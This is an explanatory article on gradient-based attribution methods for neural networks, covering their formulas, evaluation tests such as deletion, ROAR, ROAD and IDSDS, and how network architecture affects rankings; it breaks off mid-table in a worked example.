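# How gradient-based explanations vary with network architecture, and how to choose a method for a given model

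## The five methods and what each one computes

Gradient-based explanation methods are used to find which parts of an input mattered to a neural network's output. Each takes a trained network, an input and one of the network's outputs, and returns a score for every input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a graph node. The scores, arranged in the shape of the input, form an attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap. Five methods recur in the literature: the plain gradient, Input times Gradient, integrated gradients, deconvolution and guided backpropagation.

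The five methods produce five different maps for the same image and prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ordering of features and 0 means no relation. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) evaluated eight methods on six convolutional networks and four image datasets, and found that the ranking of the methods varied widely with the network, the dataset and the test. A method that did well on one model may therefore mislead on another.

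There is no single correct attribution map for a prediction. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, while the prediction is one number. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many sets of scores can add up to that number. Each method's assumptions determine which set it produces.

### Networks, logits and backward passes

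An image classifier is a network that gives an image one score per class. Its neurons are arranged in successive layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer below, usually adds a constant called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function called the activation function. In early image networks this was nearly always the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last layer outputs a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

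The forward pass computes the output from the input. The backward pass starts at the output and works back through the layers, using the chain rule to find how fast the output changes with each earlier value. Training uses the backward pass to adjust the weights, while an explanation method keeps the weights fixed and continues the pass down to the pixels. At a ReLU, the ordinary backward pass lets the signal through only if the ReLU's input was positive on the forward pass.

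Convolutional networks slide small learned filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each position. Many of these networks shrink the grids by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Transformers cut the input into pieces, such as image patches or fragments of words, and mix information between all the pieces by attention, a weighted average whose weights the network computes separately for each input. They usually have smoother activation functions than ReLU and no max pooling. Transformers and most newer convolutional networks also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and normalisation layers, which rescale values to a standard range.

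### The plain gradient measures sensitivity

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, where the score for class $c$ is $S_c(I) = w_c^{T} I + b_c$ and the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear. Close to one particular image $I_0$, however, a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the logit:

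$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, one for each channel, and the map keeps the largest absolute value. A pixel scores high if a small change to it would move the logit a lot. Simonyan and his co-authors deliberately used the logit rather than the probability. When they generated images to represent a class, optimising the probability worked badly, they thought because a class's probability can rise merely because the other classes' scores fall.

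Their evidence for the maps came from object localisation. Bounding boxes derived from the maps had a top-5 error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, compared with 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a network trained without bounding boxes, but it shows how well the maps locate an object and is only indirect evidence of what the network used to classify it.

The gradient measures sensitivity, or how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly, rather than contribution, or how much of the present score the pixel supplied. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a car detector. Sensitivity answers the question "what makes this image more/less a car?", but most users want to know what makes it a car at all. They also show the difference algebraically for a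 version that squares each derivative. The squared derivatives add up to the squared length of the gradient, so they divide up the function's local slope, not its value.

A sensitivity map can highlight pixels that are not evidence for the class being explained. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (2017)* gives the example of a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. The map can mark the flowers because repainting those pixels as rooster would raise the rooster score.

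*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives a linear example in which sensitivity and contribution rank the inputs in opposite orders. Capital after ten years is $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, with 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the total if it goes into the second investment. The contributions are 105,000 and 10,000 dollars, so the first investment supplied most of the money. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones, which is slightly confusing because both concern a single prediction. Both are valid, but for different purposes. Someone looking for the smallest change that would flip a decision needs sensitivity, and someone asking why the network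 gave this answer generally needs contribution.

### Input times Gradient and integrated gradients estimate contribution

The simplest route from sensitivity to contribution is to multiply each derivative by the value of its feature:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) used the product of gradient and input mainly as a comparison for their own method, DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT passes back each neuron's difference from its value on a reference input. They interpreted the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature went to zero. A feature scores highly only if it is present and the network responds to it.

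Because the formula multiplies the gradient by the input, a feature whose value is zero always gets a score of zero, however much the network relies on it. The preprocessing determines what zero represents. If it subtracts the average image, zero means average colour rather than black. Shrikumar and colleagues observed that the multiplication made maps look much better than the gradient alone. Some of that improvement may be illusory because, as Ancona and colleagues note, the sharpness could come from the image itself.

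The method also inherits a defect of the gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues, who proposed DeepLIFT, tested both methods on a network that detected two patterns in strings of DNA. Input times Gradient missed one of them, the sequence GATA, while DeepLIFT recovered both. The weakness is easy to reproduce in a network with one input and one ReLU, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and so is its product with the input, even though $x$ is responsible for the entire output.

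Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a straight path. The path runs from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the output under study. In the one-ReLU example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline for images and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation.

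A sum over points on the path approximates the integral. Between 20 and 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, and "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends checking the total and adding points if it is off. Input times Gradient is the crudest case, with a zero baseline and a single point at the input. It gives the same result as Integrated Gradients on linear models and on some ReLU networks.

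Completeness constrains only the total of the feature scores. Sarpong and Commey show that integrating the gradient along any smooth path between the same two endpoints gives the same total, but the path affects how that total is divided among the features. One reason to prefer the straight line is that Sundararajan and colleagues proved it is the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. No comparable proof supports a particular choice of baseline. A black baseline always gives black pixels a score of zero, which is a problem if the network recognises an object by its dark parts.

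The plain gradient, Input times Gradient and integrated gradients depend only on the function that the network computes. Two networks that give identical outputs for every input therefore get identical maps, whatever their internal layout. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance. Architecture still affects these maps, but only by influencing which function the network learns.

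### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation change the backward pass

The remaining two methods lack that property because their rules refer to individual ReLUs. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) designed deconvolution to show which image pattern activates a given feature. The procedure sets all values in that feature's layer to zero except the feature's own, then runs the network in reverse. At each max-pooling layer, it returns the signal to the position of the maximum, which the forward pass recorded as a "switch". It then sets negative values to zero, applies the layer's filters in flipped form, and repeats until it reaches the pixels.

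This looks unlike a gradient, but Simonyan and colleagues showed that every step matches the ordinary backward pass except the one at the ReLU. Write $x$ for the number that entered the ReLU on the forward pass and $R$ for the signal that arrives from above on the way back. The three rules are then:

- plain gradient: pass $R$ if $x > 0$
- deconvolution: pass $R$ if $R > 0$
- guided backpropagation: pass $R$ if $x > 0$ and $R > 0$

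Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). Their network had no max pooling, so deconvolution had no switches to use, and its images of the higher layers lost all recognisable structure. They restored sharp images by applying both conditions at each ReLU, passing the signal back only where the forward input and the signal itself were both positive. They called the result an "imputed" version of the gradient, since neither deconvolution nor guided backpropagation computes a true derivative.

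Some papers describe these rules incorrectly. Sundararajan and colleagues say deconvolution passes a signal only where the ReLU was active, but that is the condition for the plain gradient. Wang and colleagues say the guided rule removes entries that are negative in both passes, but the original rule removes entries that are negative in either.

These two methods trace which parts of the image support a unit, using signals that stay positive all the way down, so evidence against a class drops out. Their scores are not rates of change and, as Montavon and colleagues observe, do not divide up the output, so strictly the methods answer neither of the two questions above. Explaining a class score is also a new use for deconvolution. To find which regions mattered to the classifier, Zeiler and Fergus instead slid a grey square over the image and tracked the probability of the correct class. In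 one of their examples, the strongest feature in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on a car, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel.

### SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation

Experiments often compare the five methods with three others. One of these, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of an input, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. *Saliency Maps*, a textbook chapter, gives the usual settings as about 50 copies, with noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values. SmoothGrad can be used with any gradient-based method and is meant to even out rapid local fluctuations in the derivative.

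Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a late convolutional layer. It averages the gradient over each feature map $A^k$ to get a weight $\alpha_k$, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero, which gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. Software then enlarges this map to the size of the image. The map is coarse because late feature maps have far fewer positions than the image has pixels.

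Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) hands the output score down from layer to layer and keeps the total roughly constant, much as electric current divides at a junction. In its basic form, the epsilon rule, neuron $i$ receives from neuron $j$ above it the share

$$\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + b_j + \epsilon}\,R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the value of $i$ times its weight into $j$, $b_j$ is the bias, $R_j$ is the score of $j$, and $\epsilon$ is a small number, with the sign of the rest of the denominator, that prevents division by zero. Other LRP rules divide the score differently, and users often mix rules within one network.

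The same chapter compares three of these maps on VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, for a photograph of a dog beside a book. The network classified the image as "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the book. The maps alone don't show whether Grad-CAM failed or the network responded to the book.

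### The networks used in the first demonstrations

Duan and colleagues give a short list of the networks in the papers that introduced each method. The table below follows the original papers and counts only networks whose maps appear in them.

| Method | Networks | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | One convolutional network similar to AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner | ImageNet photographs |
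| Deconvolution | AlexNet and an eight-layer variant of it | ImageNet photographs |
| Guided backpropagation | A convolutional network without pooling, and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet | ImageNet photographs |
| Input times Gradient | VGG-16 and a small convolutional network | Small ImageNet photographs, DNA sequences |
| Integrated gradients | GoogLeNet, a retinal-image network, a question classifier, a translation system, a molecular graph network | Photographs, medical images, text, molecules |

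Except for integrated gradients, each method was first demonstrated on one or two convolutional networks, most of them closely related. None of the five was first demonstrated on a transformer. Later benchmarks have only partly closed this gap. Duan and colleagues left vision transformers out of theirs, reasoning that most attribution methods suit convolutional networks and do not carry over directly to transformers.

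Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) made an early comparison across architectures in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They applied guided backpropagation to AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, a much deeper network with skip connections. The maps looked more sharply focused as the networks' error rates fell, from 41.8% for AlexNet to 23.4% for ResNet-101. The researchers concluded that better networks rely on more focused features, but two images are weak evidence for this. The four networks also differ in depth, filter size and connections, and any of these differences could change how guided backpropagation behaves even if the networks relied on the same features.

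A method's settings can also depend on the network. Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 100 and 1,000 points on the path for their translation system, a recurrent network that processes a sentence word by word. They attributed this to the network being highly nonlinear.

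## How explanation methods are scored, and why scores are hard to compare between networks

Researchers usually have no correct map to check an explanation method against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who knew which features mattered to a network's output would not need to estimate them. Researchers therefore rely on substitute tests, each of which checks for something a good map should do, such as picking out pixels whose removal lowers the class score.

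Artificial data partly avoids the problem. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) describes a study by Yang and Kim, who pasted objects from one set of photographs into scenes from another and trained networks to classify either the object or the scene. Because the object's position is known, researchers can check the two networks' maps against it, but only on the dataset built for the purpose. Asking people which maps look right cannot replace this check, because a map can make sense to a person and still misrepresent what the network did.

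### Deletion and insertion

Deletion is the most widely known test. The tester sorts the pixels by their scores in the map, replaces the highest-scoring ones with a neutral value, runs the network again and records the output for the class. The tester then repeats this with more and more pixels. If $x_k$ is the image without its $k$ most relevant pixels and $m_c$ is the output for class $c$, the score is the average over $L$ steps:

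$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} m_c(x_k)$$

Suppose a linear model outputs 10, and three features contribute 6, 3 and 1 of that. Removing the features from largest to smallest contribution leaves 4, then 1, then 0, an average of 1.7. Removing them from smallest to largest leaves 9, then 6, then 0, an average of 5. So when features are removed in the order a map ranks them, most relevant first, a lower average means a better map.

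Testers can also remove the least relevant features first. If the map is good, the output should then stay high for as long as possible. This order tests whether the lowest-ranked pixels can be removed without loss, while removing the most relevant first tests whether the highest-ranked pixels matter. Gevaert and colleagues found that the scores from the two orders were nonetheless strongly related, and suggest computing only one to save time.

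Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the original pixels back. Adding the most relevant pixels first produces the same images, in reverse order, as deleting the least relevant first, so the two tests are almost identical if both run to the end. They differ in practice because testers usually stop early. Gevaert and colleagues removed at most 15% of the pixels, because an image looks less like the training images as more pixels are removed.

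No fill value is neutral. The dataset's average colour barely changes a pixel that was already close to it. Random values remove more of the information but add sharp speckle that photographs rarely contain. Blurring avoids the speckle but may leave some of the information.

### Retraining after deletion, and noisy imputation

If deleting pixels lowers the network's output, those pixels may have mattered, or the network may be failing because the image is unlike those it was trained on. Hooker and colleagues showed how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network with skip connections, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained the same architecture from scratch on images altered this way, it reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the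 task was still there.

Their test, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), computes a map for every training and test image and replaces a fixed share of the pixels, those ranked highest, with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Hooker and colleagues did this five times for each method and each share. A better map should cause a larger fall in accuracy. By this measure, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ordering of the pixels.

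An experiment on artificial data shows why retraining helps. Only 4 of 16 features carried information, and the researchers ranked those four as least important. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the useless features were removed, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones were left.

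However, the retrained network is not the one that produced the maps. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because a new network can learn to use other parts of the image, so the test measures which pixels are informative in the data rather than which ones the original network used. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) similarly notes that the class information left in the altered images limits the accuracy a new network can reach. A map could correctly identify the pixels a network relied on and still score badly if neighbouring pixels carry the same information.

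*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as cues to the class. For example, if a map marks the outline of a bird, deleting those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole.

Remove and Debias (ROAD), which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoids retraining. It removes the most relevant pixels step by step, fills each gap with a linear estimate from the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, and measures the accuracy of the original network. The filled area blends into its surroundings, so the shape of the hole is harder to detect. The amount of noise needs tuning, partly to suit the network, which is a drawback when comparing networks.

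### Localisation and stability

Localisation tests compare a map with a region that people have marked, usually the object named by the label. In the Pointing Game, a map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside the region, often with a few pixels of tolerance, and a method's score is the share of its maps that hit. Because only one point counts, large objects are easy to hit, and many methods can score close to the maximum. The energy-based version uses the whole map, dividing the sum of the positive scores inside the marked box by their sum over the full image. If the positive scores total 100 and 60 of that is inside the box, the map scores 0.6.

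A faithful map fails both versions if the network recognised a boat by the water around it.

Max-Sensitivity measures stability instead. It adds small random changes to the input, recomputes the map each time and records the largest difference:

$$\max_{\lVert y-x\rVert \le r}\ \lVert E(y)-E(x)\rVert$$

Here $E(x)$ is the map for input $x$, scaled to unit length, and $r$ limits the size of the change. Gevaert and colleagues used 50 changed copies with $r = 0.1$. Low values are better, but a map that never changes gets a perfect score. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues demonstrated this in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, where a fixed blob in the centre of the image got the best stability score. The randomisation test, which checks whether a map changes when random weights replace the learned ones, catches this failure.

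### Rank correlation and the agreement between tests

Raw scores from different tests have different units, so researchers usually compare orderings. Spearman's rank correlation between two orderings of $n$ items without ties is

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. Suppose one test ranks five methods 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 5, 3, 4. The differences are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 8. The correlation is then $1 - 48/120 = 0.6$. Some studies report Kendall's tau, which compares the methods in pairs. In the same example the tests agree on seven pairs out of ten and disagree on three, so tau is $(7-3)/10 = 0.4$. A tau of 0.4 is therefore not necessarily weaker agreement than a Spearman value of 0.6.

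Stassin and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare 14 tests on two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. They scored nine real explanation methods and three dummies: random noise, an edge filter and the central blob. None of the dummies uses the network, so a faithfulness test should rank them last. No faithfulness test did so consistently across networks and datasets. On ResNet-50, two deletion tests ranked random noise highly. No two faithfulness tests agreed significantly in every setting.

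The evidence on fill values is mixed. When Stassin and colleagues changed the fill colour, tau sometimes fell below 0.2 when the test deleted individual pixels but stayed above 0.85 when it deleted whole patches. Gevaert and colleagues found that the choice mattered less for deletion on ImageNet, with Spearman correlations of 0.85 and 0.87 between a constant fill and the two alternatives. For insertion, the correlation between constant and random fills was only about 0.55. The two studies are not directly comparable because Gevaert and colleagues correlated scores across images, while Stassin and colleagues correlated them across methods.

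### How the network changes the score

A method may score better on one network than on another because its maps are more faithful there. But the score is also calculated from the network's outputs, so it can differ between networks even if the maps are equally faithful.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and compared how the predictions of ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, ViT-S, changed. ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and once a quarter of the image was removed, they were mostly unrelated to the original class. ViT-S often kept its original prediction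 or changed to a related class.

The two networks differed in both their architecture and how patches were removed. Jain and colleagues left patches out of the transformer's input but replaced them with black squares for ResNet-50, because a convolutional network needs a complete image. Training also mattered, since ResNet-50 became much steadier after they retrained both networks on images with half the patches missing, while the transformer behaved much as before. The result shows that two networks can react very differently to the usual ways of removing a patch, but it does not isolate the effect of architecture.

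They also showed how this affects a deletion test, using maps from LIME, which switches patches off at random and fits a simple linear model to the changes in output. They tested four maps on each network: its own, one from the same architecture trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On ResNet-50, deleting the top patches changed the predictions at about the same rate for all four maps. On the transformer, its own map had the largest effect, followed by the map from the network trained with a different seed, and the other two had little effect. The test could therefore distinguish a good map from a random one only on the transformer.

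Differences in calibration, the match between a network's predicted probabilities and its actual accuracy, cause a separate problem. If the logits of a two-class classifier differ by 2, the winning class has a probability of 0.88. Deleting a patch that halves this difference lowers the probability to 0.73, a drop of 0.15. A second network with every logit doubled makes the same decisions, and its gradient map ranks the pixels in the same order, but the same deletion lowers its probability from 0.98 to 0.88, a drop of only 0.10. A deletion score based on probabilities would differ between the two networks for reasons unrelated to their maps. Using logits does not solve this, because their scale also varies between networks.

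### A single-deletion score for comparing networks

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, designed a test to deal with both problems, the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS). The procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the network on ordinary images mixed with images that lack one patch. The image is divided into 16 patches, and half of the training images lose one at random.
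2. For each test image, delete each patch in turn and record how far the logit of the target class drops.
3. Compute the map for the intact image and add up its scores within each patch.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 drops, and average it over all test images.

In symbols:

$$\mathrm{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big\langle A(x_n)_{p_m}\big\rangle,\ \big\langle f_{t_n}(x_n)-f_{t_n}(x_n^{p_m})\big\rangle\Big)$$

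where $A(x_n)_{p_m}$ is the total score of patch $p_m$ in the map for image $x_n$, $f_{t_n}$ is the logit of the target class, and $x_n^{p_m}$ is the image without that patch. The angle brackets stand for the list of values over all 16 patches.

Fine-tuning gets the network used to images with a missing patch. The patch is chosen at random, so the hole carries no information about the class. Every method is tested on the same fine-tuned network, so the comparison between methods is fair. Doubling all the logits doubles the drops caused by removing patches but doesn't change their order, so the score stays the same.

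The fine-tuning seems to change the networks little. ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images rose from 76.12% to 76.92%, and its target-class probabilities changed by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Its accuracy on images without their most damaging patch rose more, from 41.94% to 53.97%. The ranking of methods was also stable when Hesse and colleagues replaced the zero fill with random values or a blur, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with the original ranking.

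Which method scores best still depends on the test. The table gives scores for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Higher is better in every column, but scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Step-by-step deletion | Single deletion, no fine-tuning | IDSDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, absolute values | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Input times Gradient | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
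| Integrated gradients, random baseline | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |

Grad-CAM ranks first by a wide margin in step-by-step deletion, but falls below integrated gradients with a random baseline once the network has been fine-tuned to handle missing patches. Across all the methods tested, though, the rank correlation between single deletion with and without fine-tuning was 0.89, so fine-tuning mostly changed the order of methods whose scores were already close.

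IDSDS does not measure whether a map is right within a patch. Using 64 smaller patches instead of 16 gave a similar ranking, but most methods then scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to separate well. Fine-tuning took about seven hours for a ResNet-50, and the scores describe the fine-tuned network rather than the original. The test also deletes only one patch at a time. If either of two patches is enough for a network to recognise a dog, removing one may barely change the logit, even though the dog matters a great deal. A low score can therefore result from a poor map or from a network that uses patches in combination.

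Hesse and colleagues applied the test to VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Scores were much higher on VGG-16 than on the transformer, with ResNet-50 in between, and they also changed with design choices such as depth and normalisation. The methods ranked in a fairly similar order on all three networks. Architecture can therefore make every method's maps less faithful without changing which method is best.

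### The LATEC benchmark

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) tested the stability of rankings on a much larger scale. Its benchmark, LATEC, covers 17 methods and 20 tests, of which 11 measure faithfulness, six measure stability and three measure how concentrated a map is. The data are photographs and other flat images, three-dimensional medical scans, and point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. Each type of data has three datasets and three networks, two conventional and one transformer. Not every method works on every network, which leaves 7,560 combinations, each scored on 50 inputs.

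The faithfulness tests often gave conflicting results. On images, guided backpropagation ranked first of the 17 methods in two tests that correlate a map's scores with changes in output, and last in ROAD. Klein and colleagues checked whether a method's ranks across the 11 tests varied less than random ranks would. On average, they did in only 44% of cases, even with a lenient 10% significance threshold. The figure was 22% for Input times Gradient and guided backpropagation, 33% for integrated gradients and 67% for the plain gradient.

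Some of the disagreement comes from how the tests work. Tests that remove a few pixels at a time tend to agree with one another, while ROAD, which was meant to correct their weaknesses, correlates negatively with them. A test can also favor a method that it resembles. Occlusion, which slides a blank patch over the image, does well in a test that blanks out regions and badly in tests that remove single pixels. A study that uses two or three similar tests can therefore appear to confirm a ranking when it has measured the same thing several times.

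To address this, Klein and colleagues use many different tests and report how much they disagree. For each test, they take each method's median score on every combination of network and dataset, average these medians and rank the methods. They report each method's mean and median rank over all the tests, with the standard deviation. On images, the mean faithfulness ranks (lower is better) were 7.1 for Input times Gradient, 7.5 for integrated gradients, 7.6 for guided backpropagation and 10.7 for the plain gradient. The standard deviations ran from 3.0 to 5.3, so the order of the first three means very little. Expected Gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, did better, with a mean of 5.9. However, averaging does not correct for a flawed test, and a group of similar tests still carries extra weight.

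The rankings mostly held across architectures. Klein and colleagues compared each method's rank on every pair of networks and found that, for most methods, moving from a convolutional network to a transformer changed the rank no more than moving between two convolutional networks. For methods that run on both kinds of network, their average faithfulness ranks give a rank correlation between the two of about 0.72 on images, 0.88 on medical scans and 0.60 on point clouds. Expected Gradients ranked first on images for both kinds. These results suggest that methods don't need to be ranked from scratch for each architecture.

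The exceptions included Grad-CAM and its relatives, which moved more in the rankings than most methods. On images, the variant Grad-CAM++ fell from fourth to eleventh of the 14 shared methods. Klein and colleagues suggest that the late layers these methods rely on represent different things in different networks. LRP also changed, but it used different rules on transformers, so its shift partly reflects a change of method. Guided backpropagation varied more than usual even between the two convolutional networks.

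LATEC may also understate the effect of architecture. Klein and colleagues replaced some activation functions in their convolutional networks with ReLU before training, because several methods require it, and this removed a difference that might have mattered. Averaging over 11 tests can also hide changes visible in individual tests, which may partly explain why Duan and colleagues, who looked at tests separately, found less stable rankings.

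## Activation functions and biases: when Input times Gradient and integrated gradients agree

Whether Input times Gradient and integrated gradients agree depends largely on the network's activation functions and biases. On some networks the two methods return exactly the same map, so no test can rank one above the other, while on others they put the same features in opposite orders.

### A shared formula

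Ancona and colleagues made the methods easier to compare by writing them in a common form. A feature can influence the output along many paths through the network. By the chain rule, the gradient is a sum over these paths, and each path adds the product of its weights and the slopes of its activation functions. Ancona and colleagues keep the weights but replace each slope $f'(z)$ with another function $g(z)$, where $z$ is the number that enters the activation function. The score of a feature is then

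$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial^{g} S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

where $\partial^g$ stands for the modified gradient and $x'$ for the reference input.

| Method | Replacement for the slope | Reference input |
|---|---|---|
| Input times Gradient | $f'(z)$, the ordinary slope | Zero |
| LRP, epsilon rule | $f(z)/z$ | Zero |
| DeepLIFT | $\dfrac{f(z)-f(z')}{z-z'}$, where $z'$ is the value for the reference input | Chosen by the user |

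Integrated gradients keeps the ordinary slopes but averages the whole gradient along its path. The formula covers fully connected, convolutional and pooling layers, but not layers that multiply signals together, such as attention layers.

For a ReLU, $f(z)/z$ equals the slope, which is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. The epsilon rule and Input times Gradient therefore give the same map on any network whose only activation function is ReLU, with or without biases. Shrikumar and colleagues had already proved this by following the signal through two layers. The denominator in one layer's rule is a neuron's activation, which also appears in the numerator of the next layer's rule, so the two cancel. The proof needs a negligible $\epsilon$ and a denominator that includes the bias. The bias then absorbs part of the score, so LRP preserves its total exactly only in networks without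 biases, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) notes.

The two methods give different results with other activation functions. Tanh, for example, is an S-shaped function that runs from -1 to 1, and its $f(z)/z$ is the average slope between 0 and $z$. At $z = 2$ this average is 0.48, but the slope at that point is only 0.07 because the curve has almost flattened. The epsilon rule therefore passes back about seven times as much signal there as the gradient does.

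The sigmoid, which runs from 0 to 1, and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, cause a worse problem because neither is zero at $z = 0$. At $z = 0.01$ the sigmoid's output is 0.5025, so $f(z)/z$ is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. At $z = -0.01$ the ratio is about -50. A few neurons with inputs near zero can therefore dominate the map. Ancona and colleagues found that with these two functions the epsilon rule concentrated its scores on a few features and produced no meaningful maps. DeepLIFT avoids the problem by subtracting the reference output. With $z' = 0$, its ratio at $z = 0.01$ is 0.25.

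DeepLIFT also approximates integrated gradients with much less computation. It averages the slope of each activation function separately and multiplies these averages along each path through the network, whereas integrated gradients averages the product of the slopes. The results are usually close, but they can differ badly if the network multiplies signals. Ancona and colleagues give the example $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. At $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, with a zero reference, the output rises from 0 to 1. Their formulation of DeepLIFT gives each feature a score of 1, so the scores add up to twice the change in output. Integrated gradients gives 0.75 to $x_1$ and 0.25 to $x_2$.

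### How a bias can reverse the order

Suppose that a network has only ReLU activations and no biases. Multiplying its input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies every weighted sum in the first layer by $\alpha$. No sum changes sign, so the same ReLUs stay on, and the factor carries through every layer to the output:

$$F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ gives

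$$\alpha\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

and $\alpha$ cancels. The gradient is therefore the same at every point between zero and the input. Its average along the path equals its value at the input, so with a zero baseline

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x)\,d\alpha = x_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

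which is Input times Gradient.

A bias does not grow with the input, so it breaks this argument. Scaling the input up from zero can then switch ReLUs on or off along the way. Take the function

$$f(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(3a - 3) + 2b$$

at $a = 2$, $b = 2$, where the output is $3 + 4 = 7$. The ReLU is on, so the gradient is $(3, 2)$, and multiplying by the inputs gives $(6, 4)$.

Integrated gradients uses the path $(2\alpha, 2\alpha)$ from zero, along which the ReLU's input is $6\alpha - 3$. The ReLU is off for the first half of the path and on for the second, so the average derivative with respect to $a$ is 1.5 and the score for $a$ is $2 \times 1.5 = 3$. The derivative with respect to $b$ is always 2, so the score for $b$ is $2 \times 2 = 4$.

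| | Feature $a$ | Feature $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
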